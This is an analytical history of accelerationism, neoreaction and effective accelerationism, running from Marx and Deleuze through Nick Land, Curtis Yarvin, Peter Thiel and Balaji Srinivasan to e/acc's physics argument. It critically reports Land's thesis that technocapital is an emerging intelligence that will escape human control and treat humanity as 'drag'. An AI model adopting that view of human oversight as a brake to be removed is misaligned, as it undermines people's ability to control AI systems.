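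## Accelerationism in philosophy, 1972 to 2017

Accelerationists came to the idea of a self-improving machine through Karl Marx rather than through computer science. In an 1848 speech on free trade, which Nick Land quotes in the essay that Obsolete Capitalism reposted, Marx said that tariffs protect the existing order, while free trade breaks up old nations and pushes the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme. He supported free trade "in this revolutionary sense alone" because he expected capitalism to end sooner if it developed faster.

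Ten years later, in notebooks he never published, Marx described the factory worker who tends an automatic machine. He wrote that the science in the machine acts on the worker "as an alien power" and does not exist in the worker's mind. In their *Introduction* to *#Accelerate*, a 2014 anthology of accelerationist writing, Mackay and Avanessian put this passage first. In the same notebooks, Marx expected machines to save so much labour that an economy based on buying and selling it would break down. Left-wing accelerationists later built on that hope, while Land kept the idea of machinery as an alien power but abandoned the idea that the workers would win.

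### Deleuze, Guattari and Lyotard

The philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari published *Anti-Oedipus* in 1972, four years after students and strikers had shaken the French government but failed to bring it down. Deleuze and Guattari thought of desire as a productive force, not as a longing for something missing, as Freud's followers did. They thought every society channels this force through rules about family, religion and work.

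Deleuze and Guattari called the loosening of such rules "deterritorialisation". For example, custom ties a serf's labour to one lord's land. When the lord drives him off and a factory hires him, his labour becomes something anybody can buy anywhere. They thought capitalism loosens old ties more thoroughly than any earlier system. But they also thought it keeps tying people down again, for example through national borders and a revived cult of the family, which they called "reterritorialisation".

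In the passage that accelerationists quote most, Deleuze and Guattari asked which path was revolutionary. The economist Samir Amin advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market, which they compared to fascist economics. They asked whether to go further into the movement of the market instead, and "accelerate the process". They credited the phrase to Friedrich Nietzsche, who had written that nobody should check the levelling of European humanity. They put acceleration as a question, although Land says they "recommended" it, and they did not explain what a union or a government should do. In their 1980 sequel they warned that people who dismantle every structure at once may destroy themselves.

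Jean-François Lyotard went further in *Libidinal Economy* (1974). He claimed that the English poor who went into the mines and foundries had enjoyed "the mad destruction of their organic body", along with the break-up of their villages and families. He knew the claim was offensive and invited his readers to spit on him. He was attacking the left's belief that workers only suffer under capitalism. The British critic Mark Fisher later defended part of this, arguing that hardly anybody truly wants to return to the older way of life. But people can prefer a town to a village without enjoying injury, and the workers who campaigned for shorter hours and safer mines showed that they did not enjoy the damage to their bodies. Lyotard later called *Libidinal Economy* his "evil book".

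### Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit

Land, who was born in 1962 and taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, began as an enemy of capitalism. In *Fanged Noumena*, a collection of his writings from 1987 to 2007, the editors summarise an early essay in which he treated apartheid as a model of the modern nation-state. South Africa kept black workers at a distance while forcing them into its labour market, and Land thought rich countries treated poor ones the same way. He looked to a violent feminist revolution to end this arrangement.

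By 1993 Land had decided that capitalism itself would do the dissolving. The philosopher Vincent Lê argues in *The no-human future* (2026), an Aeon essay reposted by QOSHE, that both before and after this change Land wanted to break people of the belief that reality revolves around them. In Lê's account, Land first hoped that an insurrection would do this, and then came to think that machines more intelligent than people would do it better.

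In the spring of 1994 Land gave a talk called "Meltdown" at Warwick's Virtual Futures conference. RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) places the talk at ten in the morning, with most of the audience worn out from a rave the night before. The next year Land and Sadie Plant, a philosopher who wrote about women and computers, founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU). Its members, who included Fisher and the musician Kode9, mixed French theory with dance music, the occult and cyberpunk, a kind of science fiction about hackers and giant corporations. d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* describes their shared belief that cybernetic technology was evolving at an unstoppable pace. Land resigned from Warwick in 1998, had a breakdown after heavy amphetamine use, and later moved to Shanghai.

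Guariento (2017) divides Land's thought into three phases. Land started with Kant, Freud and Georges Bataille, went on to Deleuze, Guattari and cyberpunk, and finished with elaborate numerology. His argument about capital and AI belongs mainly to the middle phase.

### The argument about capital and AI

Unlike the thermostat's negative feedback, which shrinks a gap, the positive feedback that Land saw in capitalism makes growth produce more growth. If a room is 8 degrees too cold and a thermostat closes half the gap every ten minutes, the gap falls to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1, and the room settles. If a manufacturer has £100 of capital, earns 20 per cent a year and reinvests all of it, the £100 becomes £619 after ten years. If the manufacturer also buys better machines, so that the rate of return rises by two percentage points each year, it becomes about £1,264.

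Land did not set out his argument in steps, and he wrote in a style meant to overwhelm the reader. Reconstructed from several texts, it has four premises:

1. Capitalism is a positive feedback loop, in which profit pays for investment and investment brings more profit.
2. Each round of profit buys better technology, because a firm that fails to improve loses to one that does. The loop therefore gets better at growing as it grows.
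3. The loop acts as an emerging artificial intelligence. Markets solve problems that no single person could solve, and firms keep moving skill and judgement out of people and into machines.
4. Human control is a brake on the loop, and competition removes it. Firms and states that insist on keeping people in charge lose to those that do not.

In *Meltdown*, Land describes a "technocapital singularity" that began with Renaissance trade and ocean navigation. In his account, markets then "learn to manufacture intelligence", and humanity becomes "a problem, drag". Land concluded that this process will escape human control and that intelligence will continue without people.

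The claim that markets think draws partly on Friedrich Hayek, whom Land has cited as an influence. Hayek valued how prices coordinate strangers because this lets people pursue their own plans. Land kept the idea that markets process information but did not care whose plans this served.

Land's argument also differs from I. J. Good's. Good's intelligence explosion starts with a single machine, so somebody could in principle guard the laboratory or decline to switch it on. Land thought the whole economy was the machine. In "Machinic Desire" (1993) he wrote that AI would not visit people in some software laboratory, because they were already being drawn out to it. If he was right, a safety rule at one company would achieve very little, because the pressure to build the next system comes from the whole economy.

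The weakest premise is that the loop is an intelligence and not just a process with results nobody planned. A market sets prices, but those prices reflect what people want. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration* grants that Land follows real tendencies of capitalism, but doubts that capital can break away from human subjects as he hoped. Land could answer that companies already buy from other companies, and that software can trade electricity or computing power without a person wanting each purchase. That is true, but somebody still owns the software and collects the profit. Machines would need to own property, or take it, before the loop could do without people altogether.

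### Hyperstition

The CCRU's best-known invention is "hyperstition", a fiction that helps to make itself real. Land contrasted it with superstition, which is only a false belief. *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops* defines hyperstitions as "narratives able to effectuate their own reality" through feedback loops. The sociologist Robert Merton had described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, using the example of a solvent bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is failing. The CCRU extended the idea to stories that nobody had offered as predictions. For example, William Gibson made up "cyberspace" for his fiction in the 1980s, and some of the programmers who read him set out to build it.

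Forecasts can work in the same way. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers and their suppliers came to plan their work around his forecast, which helped keep it true. Land thought capitalism was especially open to hyperstition because so much of it depends on confidence.

In "Machinic Desire", as quoted on Quotewise, Land also describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space", which has to build itself out of its enemy's resources. Epoch Magazine explains that, for Land, the future AI already influences the present by selecting the paths that lead to it.

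Taken literally, this requires causes to come after their effects, and Land offered no evidence that they do. A more modest version needs only ordinary causes. Investors who expect intelligent machines pay for the research today, and their expectation can have large effects even if the machines never arrive. It is hard to tell whether Land meant more than this, since he enjoyed blurring the line between theory and fiction.

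Hyperstition also conflicts with the rest of his argument. If stories can change what happens, the future is not settled, and people could tell different stories. Guariento sees a "dead end" in claiming both that hyperstitions have power and that history leads to the machine whatever anyone does. Predictions can also defeat themselves. The CCRU's collection on hyperstition included an essay called "Y2Panik", a reference to the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments believed the warning, repaired their software, and saw few serious failures. Warnings about AI could help to bring about what they predict or help to prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's helped to get DeepMind started, but another warning might persuade governments to stop AI development.

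### Limits, states and advocates

Most runaway processes burn out, as when bacteria in a dish multiply until they have eaten their food. In "Circuitries" (1992), Land quoted a cyberneticist who thought that unchecked positive feedback destroys the system it occurs in. Land replied that this is true of "short-range" runaway, which cancels itself, but not of "long-range" runaway, in which a system redesigns itself while it grows. An economy, unlike the bacteria, can develop new sources of energy. Manufacturers, for example, were already turning to electricity by the time steam power reached its limits.

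This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every growth curve must soon flatten, because it shows that a system can escape a limit. It does not show that the system will keep escaping limits faster and faster. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. This is positive feedback at a steady rate, as in the manufacturer's £619 case rather than the £1,264 case.

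In *Meltdown*, Land also dated the thresholds of the process: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The first gap is 256 years and each later one is half the one before, so the series converges on 2012. Below the list he wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." The meltdown did not happen in 2012. His looser forecast in "Circuitries", that it might take "a few decades" for artificial intelligence to surpass biological intelligence, now looks far more plausible.

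Another objection is that capital cannot escape the state because it depends on it. Courts enforce contracts, the Pentagon bought the first microchips, and governments rescued banks in 2008. Land's best reply is that states compete too. A government that holds its industries back becomes poorer and weaker than its neighbours, so governments end up serving the loop. *Meltdown* describes deregulation and the state driving each other on in an arms race, and praises the special economic zones where China's Communist Party allowed markets.

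Rivalry between states makes restraint harder, as Vernor Vinge also argued, but does not always prevent it. In 1987 governments agreed to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they later phased most of them out, although each country could have gained by letting the others bear the cost. Substitutes for those chemicals were fairly cheap, however, and substitutes for AI may not be. Land himself seems to have become less sure that competition would defeat attempts at restraint. Lê has argued that the bailouts of 2008 convinced Land that states could slow capitalism more than he had thought. In 2012 Land attacked democracy in "The Dark Enlightenment".

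The hardest question for Land is why an unstoppable process needs advocates. One answer is that governments can still delay it, but this weakens the claim that it is inevitable. He gave a more interesting answer in "Circuitries", where he wrote that "whatever we do will be what made us have to do it". The process exists only through the engineers, investors and writers who carry it out, so their enthusiasm is part of it, and it can be inevitable and still need them to act.

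That makes advocacy consistent with inevitability, but it gives nobody a reason to join in, because regulators and protesters are just as much products of the same world. Land tends to treat opponents' reasons as symptoms of what he calls the "Human Security System", the defences by which people protect their idea of themselves. The philosopher Reza Negarestani objects in TripleAmpersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) that such a position "immunizes itself against reasons". Anyone who explains away every argument against a theory also gives up the means of showing that it is true.

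Slavoj Žižek argues in *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment*, published in Compact, that accelerationists are "far too optimistic", even though they predict human extinction. He says they assume history has a destination, even a horrible one, when it may never reach one. The four premises allow for this, since competition could remove human control without putting any single intelligence in its place.

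### Noys and the left-wing version

Benjamin Noys named accelerationism in 2010, in a book that criticised French philosophy and did not mention Land. *A Marxist heresy?* explains that he treated it as one case of "affirmationism", a wider habit of affirmation in recent European philosophy. He summed up the accelerationist attitude as "the worse the better". Some accelerationists call this a caricature and deny that they want to hasten a revolution by making life worse. The slogan fits Marx's speech on free trade, which Land counts as an early accelerationist text, but it fits Land badly because he was not waiting for a revolution.

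Noys agrees that accelerationists were right to question the left's fear of technology, but thinks they mostly replaced it with enthusiasm. In his view, they made technology into a myth and so neglected the practical question of who controls it. He calls merging with the machine a "pseudo-solution". This is a fair criticism of Land, but the left-wing accelerationists had made control of technology their main subject.

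In May 2013 Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* on the website Critical Legal Thinking. They were responding to the 2008 financial crisis and to the Occupy protests, which had filled city squares in 2011 and changed little. They complained that the left had retreated into "folk politics", meaning small local projects, marches and endless meetings. They thought these methods could not work against climate change and global finance.

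Williams and Srnicek argued that Land "confuses speed with acceleration", because capitalism moves fast but only in profitable directions. It had promised space travel and shorter working hours but delivered patent wars and slightly better gadgets. John Maynard Keynes had predicted in 1930 that people would eventually work three hours a day, but work was instead spreading into the evenings. Williams and Srnicek also revived Deleuze and Guattari's point, which Land had left out, that capitalism reterritorialises. Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, for example, had deregulated markets while preaching Victorian family values.

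Williams and Srnicek wanted to take over the factories, networks and logistics systems that capitalism had built, rather than smash them, and put them to other uses, with economic planning in place of the market. Their example was Project Cybersyn, which the socialist government of Chile began in 1971. Its engineers linked state-owned factories to the capital by telex so that managers could spot shortages early, and in 1972 officials used the network to keep supplies moving during a strike by truck owners. The military coup of 1973 ended the project. Williams and Srnicek admitted that both Cybersyn and the Soviet experiments with computer planning had failed, and blamed the politics and technology of the time.

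Williams and Srnicek rejected technological determinism. "Never believe that technology will be sufficient to save us," they wrote, and they called for think tanks, media reform and new forms of class power. Unlike Land's accelerationism, which required no one to act, theirs depended on a political movement that did not yet exist.

The manifesto does not address Hayek's argument about what central planners cannot know. Faster computers solve only part of this problem, because managers have reasons to misreport what they know. The manifesto also gives "secrecy, verticality, and exclusion" a place in politics, without saying how the public would remove planners who misused them.

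Franco Berardi, who had argued with Barbrook and Cameron in the 1990s, raised a different objection from the left. According to *Critique of Accelerationism*, he held that acceleration only adds to the power of capital, and he recommended irony, art and a kind of therapy instead. His doubt about who gains from acceleration is reasonable, but his alternative would leave the ownership of technology unchanged. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Williams and Srnicek kept much of their programme, including automation, a shorter working week and a universal basic income. They dropped the word "accelerationism" because too many people had taken it to mean making things worse.

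### Land's introduction of 2017

Land answered the manifesto in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). He thought Williams and Srnicek had invented a "wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and the acceleration of technology. He defined capital as whatever speeds society up, and by that definition any left-wing programme that did so would be capitalist.

Land's point holds only because he defines the words to suit it. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and American taxpayers paid for the moon landings and the early internet. If all of this counts as capital, the word no longer refers to private ownership and markets, and a government cannot use Land's claim to decide whether to own a railway or a laboratory. The historical record better supports a narrower claim. Planned economies could concentrate on a few great projects, but none has kept up with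 market economies across the whole range of technology.

By then, Land wrote, the left-wing version had turned back into ordinary socialism, and younger writers online had taken up "unconditional accelerationism", the view that nobody could or should do anything about the process. The people who later brought him a wide readership had different aims. The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* reports that Marc Andreessen lists him as a "patron saint". The founders of e/acc borrowed from him but promised that the machines would serve humanity.

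The essay's main addition to Land's 1990s argument is the claim that technological change outruns political deliberation. Land compared this to a hydrogen bomb, in which one explosion crushes the fuel inwards and sets off a larger one. He thought the collapse of the time for decisions and the explosive growth of modern industry likewise drive each other.

Land assumed that technology keeps moving while people deliberate. That is sometimes true, as when a new product spreads before legislators can finish a bill, but researchers have also paused work to deliberate. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, met at Asilomar in California the following February to agree on safety rules, and then resumed their work.

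## Technology investors and the critique of democracy, 2007 to 2022

The libertarians around *Wired* had expected networked computers to shrink the state with little resistance. By 2007, governments were spending more than ever and had learned to enforce their laws online. Some techno-libertarians began looking for ways to leave democratic states, and a few wanted to replace democracy with a system run more like a company.

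Silicon Valley's critics of democracy borrowed the terms "exit" and "voice" from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman wrote that people let down by an organisation can leave it, as a diner changes restaurants (exit), or stay and try to change it, as a voter does (voice). He thought that exit sometimes weakens voice. When a state school gets worse, the parents who care most may be the first to move their children, and the school loses the people most likely to improve it. But exit can also help voice. In 1989, the escape of East Germans through Hungary encouraged others to march at home. The Silicon Valley critics mostly treated exit as a substitute for voice.

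### *The Sovereign Individual*

In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), the American investment writer James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times* of London, predicted that the rich would leave their countries in large numbers. Governments can tax a steel mill because its owner can't move it, but they can't as easily seize encrypted money or tax a business made up of a few skilled people with computers. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected that as more wealth took these forms, governments would lose much of their tax revenue and compete for rich residents. They thought the nation-state would "devolve like an unwieldy conglomerate". A section of the book called "Entry, Exit and Voice" compares a citizen to a company's customer, as China Heritage's *Contra Trump* points out.

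Governments responded by cooperating, and more than 100 countries now exchange information about foreigners' bank accounts. Rich countries still collect about a third of national income in tax, much as they did in 1997. Davidson and Rees-Mogg were closer to the truth about companies. The average corporate tax rate in rich countries fell from about 32 per cent in 2000 to under 24 per cent in 2022, partly because governments were competing for investment. But in 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum rate of 15 per cent.

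In his preface to the 2020 edition, Peter Thiel contrasted AI, which he thought might let a central government plan a whole economy, with cryptography, which might spread power among individuals. Five years later he complained that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025).

### Curtis Yarvin's company-state

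Curtis Yarvin, a programmer in San Francisco, started the blog *Unqualified Reservations* in April 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. The historian Joshua Tait, quoted in Commonweal, calls him the "founding theorist" of neoreaction. According to emptywheel (2025), Yarvin's first post treated violence as an engineering problem rather than a moral one. He wanted to find out who really holds power and turn that power into property, so that nobody has a reason to fight over it. A lobby that can reliably get laws passed, for example, would receive shares in the state and collect dividends.

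That August he named the system neocameralism, after the governing philosophy of Frederick the Great of Prussia. "To a neocameralist, a state is a business which owns a country," he wrote in *Against political freedom* (Unqualified Reservations, 2007). Shareholders elect a board, which hires and fires the managers, and the residents are customers.

Yarvin illustrated this with a property tax. Each owner names a price for his property, pays tax on that price and must sell to anyone who offers it. This discourages owners from naming too high a price, which raises their tax, or too low a price, which could lose them the property. At a fixed rate of 2 per cent, property worth $100 billion in total would earn the state $2 billion a year, and a crime wave that cut property values by a tenth would cost it $200 million a year. Yarvin concluded that shareholders would want a safe, pleasant country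 whose government kept its promises.

Residents would have no vote. Yarvin separated personal freedom, such as the freedom to trade or choose a doctor, from political freedom, the freedom to influence the government. He argued that a secure ruler would have no reason to restrict personal freedom, and that residents would not need political freedom. He blamed the wars of the twentieth century on democracy and found it hard to imagine the First World War if the Stuarts, Bourbons, Hohenzollerns, Habsburgs and Romanovs had still ruled. But the Hohenzollerns, Habsburgs and Romanovs did rule in 1914, and they took their countries into that war with conscript armies.

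Yarvin's comparison of residents with customers is also weak, because leaving a state is much harder than avoiding a shop. A resident has to leave a job, a language and relatives, and find another state that will let him in. In *Patchwork* (2008), written as Moldbug, Yarvin proposed a great many small states competing for residents who were free to leave. This would help people whom other states wanted, but no state would have to admit the old, the sick or the unskilled. Yarvin saw this problem. He joked about turning unproductive residents into fuel, then suggested sealing them in cells with virtual reality. The editor of his archive, *Unqualified Reservations*, warns readers not to take everything he wrote literally, but the suggestion doesn't solve the problem even if it was satire.

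Yarvin offered Singapore and Dubai as rough models, but a company with shareholders has governed a large country before. From 1765 the East India Company, whose shareholders in London elected its directors, collected the taxes of Bengal. It kept collecting most of them through the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed a large part of the population. Its officials also enriched themselves at the Company's expense, and in 1773 it needed a government loan. Yarvin could fairly call this bad management that lost the shareholders money, but the Bengalis suffered first, and they could neither vote the Company out nor easily leave.

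Yarvin likes to say that Apple is a monarchy and makes better laptops than a government department would. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made the deeper objection that Apple's chief executive can't keep the shareholders' money because the American state would stop him. A sovereign state has no higher authority to restrain its chief executive, so it has to create for itself the law that companies rely on.

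Yarvin had once proposed to solve this by making the army's weapons fire only with a code and giving the directors, who might live abroad, a key that overrode the ruler's. Anomaly UK (2016), a blogger sympathetic to Yarvin, agreed that shareholders could not control a state without such locks but doubted that they were practical. Whoever designed and maintained the locks would also have a good chance of seizing power.

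Alexander's main complaint is that Yarvin has since dropped his own safeguards. In his early blog, Yarvin warned that a right-wing populist who won an election could turn out like Hitler. He later supported Trump, and Alexander found that Trump's administration met none of sixteen conditions Yarvin had set.

### Thiel's essay of 2009

In April 2009 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an online debate in Cato Unbound about whether libertarians should take part in politics. Thiel wrote in his essay, *The Education of a Libertarian*, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." Governments had just responded to a financial crisis with more debt and intervention, and he had concluded that "capitalism simply is not that popular with the crowd". He argued that since the 1920s, growth in the number of welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women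 had made elections harder for libertarians to win. After an outcry, he added that he did not want to take the vote from anyone but had little hope that voting would improve things.

Thiel therefore wanted to escape politics through technology. He named three places to go: the internet, outer space and "seasteads", settlements floating outside any country's waters. The 1994 Magna Carta had predicted that technology would win on its own, but Thiel rejected the idea that technology has "a momentum or will of its own". He described "a deadly race between politics and technology" that one person's work might decide.

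Brian Doherty, a libertarian journalist, replied in the same debate that activism had made some slow but real gains, and that even seasteaders would have to persuade people to join them. Thiel's history is also selective. Voters in Britain and the United States elected governments that cut taxes and deregulated in the 1980s, and the freedom index that Cato itself helps to publish usually ranks democracies such as Switzerland, New Zealand and Denmark at the top. Thiel could answer that those countries still tax heavily, but that would narrow his complaint from freedom in general to taxes.

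Thiel gave $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute, which Patri Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, helped to found in 2008, but seasteading went badly. In 2019 an American bitcoin investor and his partner lived briefly in a floating cabin off Thailand. The Thai government accused them of threatening the country's sovereignty, and the navy towed the cabin away.

By then Thiel had gone back to voice, trying to change politics from within. He spoke for Trump at the Republican convention in 2016 and gave more than $1 million towards his election (Chait, 2016, *Peter Thiel and the Authoritarian-Libertarian Alliance for Trump*). The change is understandable, because a man who believes that politics is closing off every escape has a reason to take part in it, especially if he has the money to influence it.

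### "The Dark Enlightenment"

Nick Land combined these arguments with accelerationism in *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), a series of online essays. He quoted Thiel on freedom and democracy, adopted Yarvin's company-state and summed up that model as "No voice, free exit". The journalist Michael Lind had written in 2011 that if libertarianism was incompatible with democracy, nobody needed to pay attention to libertarians. Land replied that many of them no longer wanted attention because they were looking for an exit.

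Land's case against democracy is mostly about incentives. He took from the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe the argument that a king looks after his country because he owns it and will leave it to his heirs, while an elected politician is only a temporary caretaker. A government's opponents can spend whatever it saves, so each side has a reason to spend first. Land thought voters had bad incentives too. "You decide what you do, but then vote on the consequences," he wrote. His example was Greece, then close to bankruptcy. Because Greece was in the euro, it had been able to borrow at nearly German interest rates, so it got no warning from rising rates that it was borrowing too much.

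Land's critique drew on his philosophy of the 1990s, when he had expected competition to sweep human control aside. He now described democracy as a parasite that lives on economic progress and dulls market signals. Yarvin wanted order and contented residents, but Land saw the company-state mainly as a way for capital to exit democracy and escape its restraints.

The Greek case is weaker than Land made it sound. Denmark and Switzerland also hold free elections and have kept their public debt low, and the shared currency, not elections, muffled the warning he described. Kings do not always look after their property either. Philip II of Spain defaulted on his debts four times. The economist Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues estimated in 2019 that becoming democratic makes a country about 20 per cent richer after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. Land had argued that wealth produces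 democracy and not the reverse, but the study allowed for this possibility by comparing countries whose economies had followed similar paths before some became democratic.

Land also repeated Yarvin's question about the evidence that people everywhere are born with the same mental potential, and he called the taboo on racism a religious dogma. That does not help his case against democracy, since the argument for equal votes does not depend on equal abilities. People need a vote because rulers tend to neglect those who have none.

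### Balaji Srinivasan and the network state

In October 2013, Balaji Srinivasan, an engineer who had co-founded a genetic-testing company, used Hirschman's terms in "Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit", a talk to start-up founders. He compared the United States to Microsoft, an ageing company that clever people leave to start something better. He proposed an "opt-in society", eventually outside the United States and run by technology. He said that Silicon Valley was already taking over the work of older centres of power, such as Hollywood and the New York newspapers, which would blame Silicon Valley for the damage.

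*The Network State* (2022) turned these ideas into a plan. A founder gathers people online around one moral cause, such as a healthier diet. The members learn to act together, raise money and buy houses or land in many places, staying connected as one community through the internet. They publish a running count of their members, income and property, and once the numbers are large enough they ask existing governments to recognise them as a state. Members who dislike how the founder runs the community can leave, and at least in the early stages this option largely replaces elections.

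The plan's weakest step is recognition. Land that a community buys stays under the laws of the country it is in, and that country's government has little reason to give up its courts and taxes there. In Honduras, investors built a semi-independent city called Próspera under a 2013 law that let such zones write many of their own rules. Próspera's investors included Pronomos Capital, a fund for new cities that Patri Friedman ran and Thiel had put money into. In 2022, after an election, the Honduran congress repealed the law, and the company behind Próspera demanded nearly $11 billion in compensation.

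Srinivasan can reply that countries have always begun without recognition, and that small states already sell things such as company registration and internet domains to outsiders. But such communities often fail long before they approach any government. One founder, writing in the Global Governance Programme's *Functional local & network sovereignties*, says his group set up its own water, power and housing in rural Texas with almost no official involvement. But he thinks earlier back-to-the-land movements changed little because they turned inwards, could not build local economies and relied too much on consensus.

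### Money, friendship and influence

e-flux's *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* casts Thiel as a king and Yarvin and Land as his knights. The known facts support something looser. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested in Tlon, the software company that Yarvin co-founded. In 2017 BuzzFeed News published emails in which Yarvin said that he had been "coaching Thiel" and had watched the 2016 election results at his house. The emails are good evidence that the two men knew each other, but for the coaching there is only Yarvin's word. Srinivasan also corresponded with Yarvin. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that in 2013 he had suggested to Yarvin setting neoreaction's readers on a hostile journalist. J. D. Vance, whose 2022 Senate campaign Thiel financed, cited Yarvin in a 2021 podcast.

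No comparable record connects Thiel to Land. An investment in Yarvin's software also does not prove that Thiel wants a company-state. He could have come to doubt democracy by reading *The Sovereign Individual* and older libertarian books rather than blogs. In his 2025 lectures he called himself a "humble classical liberal", as Reason reported, and said he worried about a ruler who unites political and religious power.

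### Thiel, stagnation and the Antichrist

Since about 2008 Thiel has argued that technological progress has been slow since the 1970s everywhere except in computing. Phones improved, but the cheap energy, fast travel and cures for disease that people had expected did not arrive. He thinks a society without growth turns violent, because one person can then gain only what another loses. In June 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that AI was perhaps as important as the internet had been in the late 1990s, and that little else was advancing. So he thinks slowing AI would slow nearly all the progress still being made.

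In September and October 2025, Thiel put this argument into religious terms in four private lectures in San Francisco. Christian tradition expects an Antichrist, a deceiver who rules the world before its end. Thiel said that in this century the Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He argued that people would become so afraid of nuclear war, climate change or AI that they would accept a world government promising "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul. He called Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He had once helped to fund Yudkowsky's institute.

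The lectures are easier to follow as an argument about exit. People and money can leave a badly governed country for another, but under a single world government they would have nowhere to go, and a mistake could last for ever. This serious worry applies to some proposals about AI, such as a worldwide halt, which would need powerful inspectors. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike. But strict international rules don't require a world state. Inspectors have checked nuclear sites in most countries for half a century, and those countries still govern themselves.

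Thiel took the lectures to Paris and Rome in 2026 and wrote a second essay on the subject with Sam Wolfe for the religious magazine *First Things*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observed that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, thinks that Thiel's wealth, influence and surveillance technology make him a better candidate for the Antichrist. Neither point shows that Thiel is wrong about world government. Lichtenberg's more damaging objection is that nobody can discuss whether a rule is good once the people proposing it are said to be working for the Antichrist, even unwittingly.

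Thiel has since applied the idea to particular people. In Aspen in June 2026, he said that Pope Leo XIV was inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation, according to *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026). In Nashville that autumn, he accused the pope and Barack Obama of using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular, and said effective altruism had "brainwashed" many of the people who work on AI. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reported the Nashville remarks from recordings that Politico had obtained.

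The charge about China fits badly with the fear of a world state. Rules that bind only Western companies may help China, but they leave the world divided, so people who dislike them can still go elsewhere. Rules that also bind China would not give it an advantage. Thiel can fear both outcomes, but no single law could cause both. His warning about world government applies to a global ban on advanced AI, but not to a safety test that one country requires and its neighbour does not.

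## Effective accelerationism and its argument from physics, 2022 to 2026

In May 2022 four pseudonymous Twitter users announced a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The name was a jab at effective altruism, whose followers try to find the most effective ways of doing good and fund much of the research on AI safety. One of the four, Beff Jezos, later admitted that his announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Several readers had replied to ask what e/acc was.

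The founders worked out their ideas in Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms, and wrote up one long session as their first blog post. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) added an argument from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They claimed that the universe favours whatever captures and uses more energy, and that people should therefore help technology and markets grow.

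Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on AI for quantum computers at Google. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast Manifold, he said that he had felt watched at Google and chose the name so that people would connect him with Amazon. He also wanted readers to judge his ideas without knowing his job. He thought Twitter's algorithm pushed every debate towards two extremes, and he deliberately took the one opposite the AI safety camp, so some of e/acc's early writing is more extreme than his considered views.

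The movement grew quickly in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful models for at least six months. The New Atlantis observed that e/acc attracted many technologists who did not work on AI but were tired of public hostility to their industry. Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their profiles. Bayeslord insisted that the movement supported work on making AI reliable and objected only to "apocalyptoids" and power-hungry people.

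On 1 December 2023 Forbes identified Verdon as Jezos, with the help of a university forensics centre that compared recordings of Jezos and Verdon speaking. Forbes argued that the public had an interest in knowing who he was. The Jezos account then had about 67,100 followers, according to Studio Dirt.

By then Verdon was running Extropic, a chip company he had founded with Trevor McCourt in 2022, which had just raised $14.1 million. An ordinary chip uses energy to hold each bit at 0 or 1 despite the random motion of electrons. Extropic designs circuits whose bits flicker between 0 and 1 with a probability that the program sets. This could suit AI models that work by drawing random samples, since the circuit's noise supplies the randomness. In 2025 the company's researchers estimated that such hardware could match a graphics processor on a simple image test with about one ten-thousandth of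 the energy. Verdon told Manifold that the gain would be "10,000 times more intelligence per watt", a much broader claim than an estimate for one simple test can support.

### The argument in steps

The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* are a list of short points, some of them obscure. Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Living things survive and reproduce by taking in free energy, which is energy that can do work, and giving off heat.
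2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and turn it into more entropy.
3. Evolution, intelligence and capitalism are all cases of this adaptation. Intelligence finds new sources of energy, and markets direct resources to the companies that make best use of them.
4. A larger and cleverer civilisation that uses more energy is therefore following the "will of the universe".
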